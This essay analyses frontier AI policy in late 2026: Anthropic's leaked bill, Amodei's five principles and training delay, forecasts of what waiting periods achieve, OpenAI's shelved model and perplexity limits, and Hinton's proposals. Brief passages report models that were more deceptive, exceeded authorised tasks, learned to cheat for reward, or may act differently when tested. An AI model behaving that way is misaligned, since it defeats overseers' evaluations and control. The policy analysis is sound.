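On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress in preparation for such a law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

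The requirement to show imminent risk was perhaps the biggest weakness. Hinton and Amodei both say that people do not yet understand these systems well enough to know how dangerous they are. If they are right, the government would often be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and so could not stop the model. The leak was useful evidence for critics who suspected that Anthropic wanted only regulation that suited it, because the company had privately asked for weaker rules than its chief executive's public warnings seemed to call for.

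### Amodei's second essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
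2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make the wait much longer.
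5. *Pacing the frontier.* The government would set thresholds of capability. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei also wants the government to have the power, under a defined administrative process, to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. This would add the power to punish that Karpf had found missing from the September plan. Evaluators could then take alarming findings to an agency with the authority to act.

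The principles are also noticeably stricter than the leaked bill. They include licensed testers and do not require the government to prove imminent catastrophe in court. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He adds that companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both points. How much Anthropic has moved will become clearer when it turns the principles into a bill, since it is easier to be strict in an essay than in a legal text.

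Amodei still rejects a pause. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Hinton would presumably ask how the company could know. His rule about superintelligence would hold a developer back even if it were only uncertain about safety, while Amodei's promise applies only once Anthropic has concluded that safe AI is not possible.

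### What Anthropic delayed

The essay also announced several steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. Press reports tended to conflate them, and some headlines described a pause in releasing the next model, though the main news was a delay in training it.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has in effect stolen the model. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

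Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh writes that the pause will last until the company has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. The pause affects customers, but Anthropic can still use new models itself.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei presents this wait as an experiment and a small first version of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

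Nolan reported that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves may prove more important than the dates, because reassigning experienced researchers may improve a company's safety work for years, while a six-week wait achieves little if the company then carries on with the same staff. Parekh adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search.

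Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The discovery does not contradict Amodei, because finding a weakness is not the same as losing control of a model. But it shows why a company might want better protection for its weights before training something stronger, since a thief with such a model could secretly look for more weaknesses.

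Investors seemed not to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, Nolan reported. Shareholders may have decided that six weeks was too short to matter. David Sacks had dared the company to slow down, assuming this would be costly, so the rise in the share price makes the delay a weaker test of sincerity than he intended.

### Why six weeks might mean two or three days

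The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The day after the essay came out, it published an estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the big training run is delayed. Researchers still test ideas, improve their methods and run smaller experiments with the help of existing models, and the run can use what they have learned when it begins in January. But the company loses the help that the new model would have given to research if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

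A simplified example shows how a delay of weeks can set a company back by only days. Suppose a company waits six weeks to use a new AI model that would make its research 6 per cent faster than the current one does. Six per cent of 42 days is about 2.5, so the company ends up about two and a half days behind where it would have been. If the new model made research 50 per cent faster, the company would lose 21 days of work at the old pace. The AI Futures Project's model is much more complicated, but its answer also depends on how much better the next AI model is at research than the current one.

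Waiting periods cause more delay because they apply to each new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence. Lifland used the same forecasting model for two earlier milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

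| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

These figures come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland's are medians with wide uncertainty. They also assume that companies adopt the wait early and keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, the group assumed a start in January 2027 and applied it to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposed rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several that are each too small to count.

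The model's results also depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. They all now expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. But METR's estimate was highly uncertain. If AI helps research less than the forecasters think, temporarily keeping the newest model out of research slows progress less, so the delays are shorter.

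"A six-week delay is very substantial," Amodei wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). According to Parekh, his reason is that competing American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it by releasing a model six weeks late.

He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can hurt a company's sales without postponing dangerous AI by much. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. If the company trains a better aligned model in January than it would have in November, and fewer people can steal it, the delay has made people safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

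The estimates are more damaging to Amodei's larger aim. In September he hoped that pacing would add a year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 126 days, about a third of a year, and even that would require a law. They conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain the time he wanted. That judgement seems fair for anything Anthropic is doing by itself, but it may be too harsh on the legal framework as a whole, since an agency could lengthen the wait and a model could be held back indefinitely under the fifth principle.

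### Critics who wanted more

Olle Häggström, who writes a newsletter on AI risk, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he says the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless, and supposes that it might take only six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and less in practice because research would continue during them.

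Lifland was more positive and supported the first three principles, but disagreed with Amodei about what safety requires. Amodei writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he says little in the essay about agreements with other countries. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, a deal with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

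Its other disagreement is about the fifth principle, which requires someone to judge whether a company's safety work has kept up with its model's capabilities. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough for that yet. The group would rather limit how much computing power a company can use for AI research. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity, whereas Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute could not agree on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. But a cap on computing power restricts harmless research along with the dangerous kind, and doesn't reward a company for being careful.

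Some of the anger predated the essay. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke at the protest. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei had signed that organisation's statement on extinction three years before.

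### OpenAI's shelved model and its yardstick

In September, two months before Anthropic delayed an unfinished model, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

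OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is one of the clearest cases of alignment tests changing what a large company did, and no law or agreement required it. But the decision applied to only one model, and OpenAI released a successor within about two months. Shelving a model also does not limit how quickly the company trains the next one.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

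An agreement like this needs a measure of capability that rival companies will accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

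A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. A perfect predictor would score 1. A fair comparison between companies' models has to use the same passages and adjust for the fact that models split text into pieces of different sizes.

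The measure usually stays useful for longer than an ordinary benchmark, because models eventually get nearly everything right on the benchmark but can still get better at predicting text. It also takes companies little extra work to produce, because they already have to calculate how well a model predicts text in order to train it. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

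On 4 December Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement learning* is the stage in which a company rewards a model for doing tasks well. It can make a model far better at hacking or running experiments without making it much better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their abilities as agents. If companies agreed to cap perplexity, they would have a strong reason to put their effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap would hardly limit.

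That would be unfortunate for safety in particular, because rewards for high scores taught Anthropic's experimental model to cheat. A limit that encouraged more of this training might slow one kind of progress and speed up the kind that worries Amodei. Kaplan's criticism does not rule out using perplexity with other measures, perhaps tests of what agents can do and the amount of computing power a company uses.

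The two companies' proposals would also restrict different things. Anthropic's waiting period limits how soon a new model can help build the next one, but not how capable models eventually become. OpenAI's plan would hold models at a given level of capability until a lab could justify going further, no matter how quickly it had reached that level. In that respect OpenAI's proposal is closer to Hinton's rule about superintelligence, provided that companies agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

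### Hinton in October and November

Hinton's October proposal went further than his radio interview. He proposed that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do, whereas Amodei's framework would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. This difference in the burden of proof is important when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier models. A developer might then be able to go ahead under Amodei's framework but would have to wait under Hinton's. Amodei's principles are stricter in another way, because they also cover training and internal use.

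Hinton's own concerns point to a weakness in the comparison with medicines. Drug trials are informative because a drug should affect later patients much as it affected those in the trial. An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so a regulator that asked for proof of safety could receive excellent results that meant very little. If the regulator insisted on better evidence, companies might wait years for approval, which would slow AI far more than anything Amodei has asked for.

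Hinton still did not expect AI development to stop. He thought there might be a year or two left to prepare, and setting up a regulator with enough expert staff could easily take that long. If he is right, the embedded evaluators already at work may have to do part of the regulator's job until it is ready.

In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton repeated the September warning with more urgency. According to Field, he said that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. The praise for Anthropic that Kennedy reported on 20 November came before the second essay, so it can't count as support for the five principles or for the 14-day wait.

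In a letter, about 400 scientists called for an international body to contain AI. Hinton had suggested in 2025 that countries set up institutes for training benevolent AI, which governments could run without revealing much about their own most powerful systems. A containment body, however, would have to know what those systems could do and whether anyone was building something more dangerous. For that it would need access to countries' servers, which Hinton had said no government would grant.
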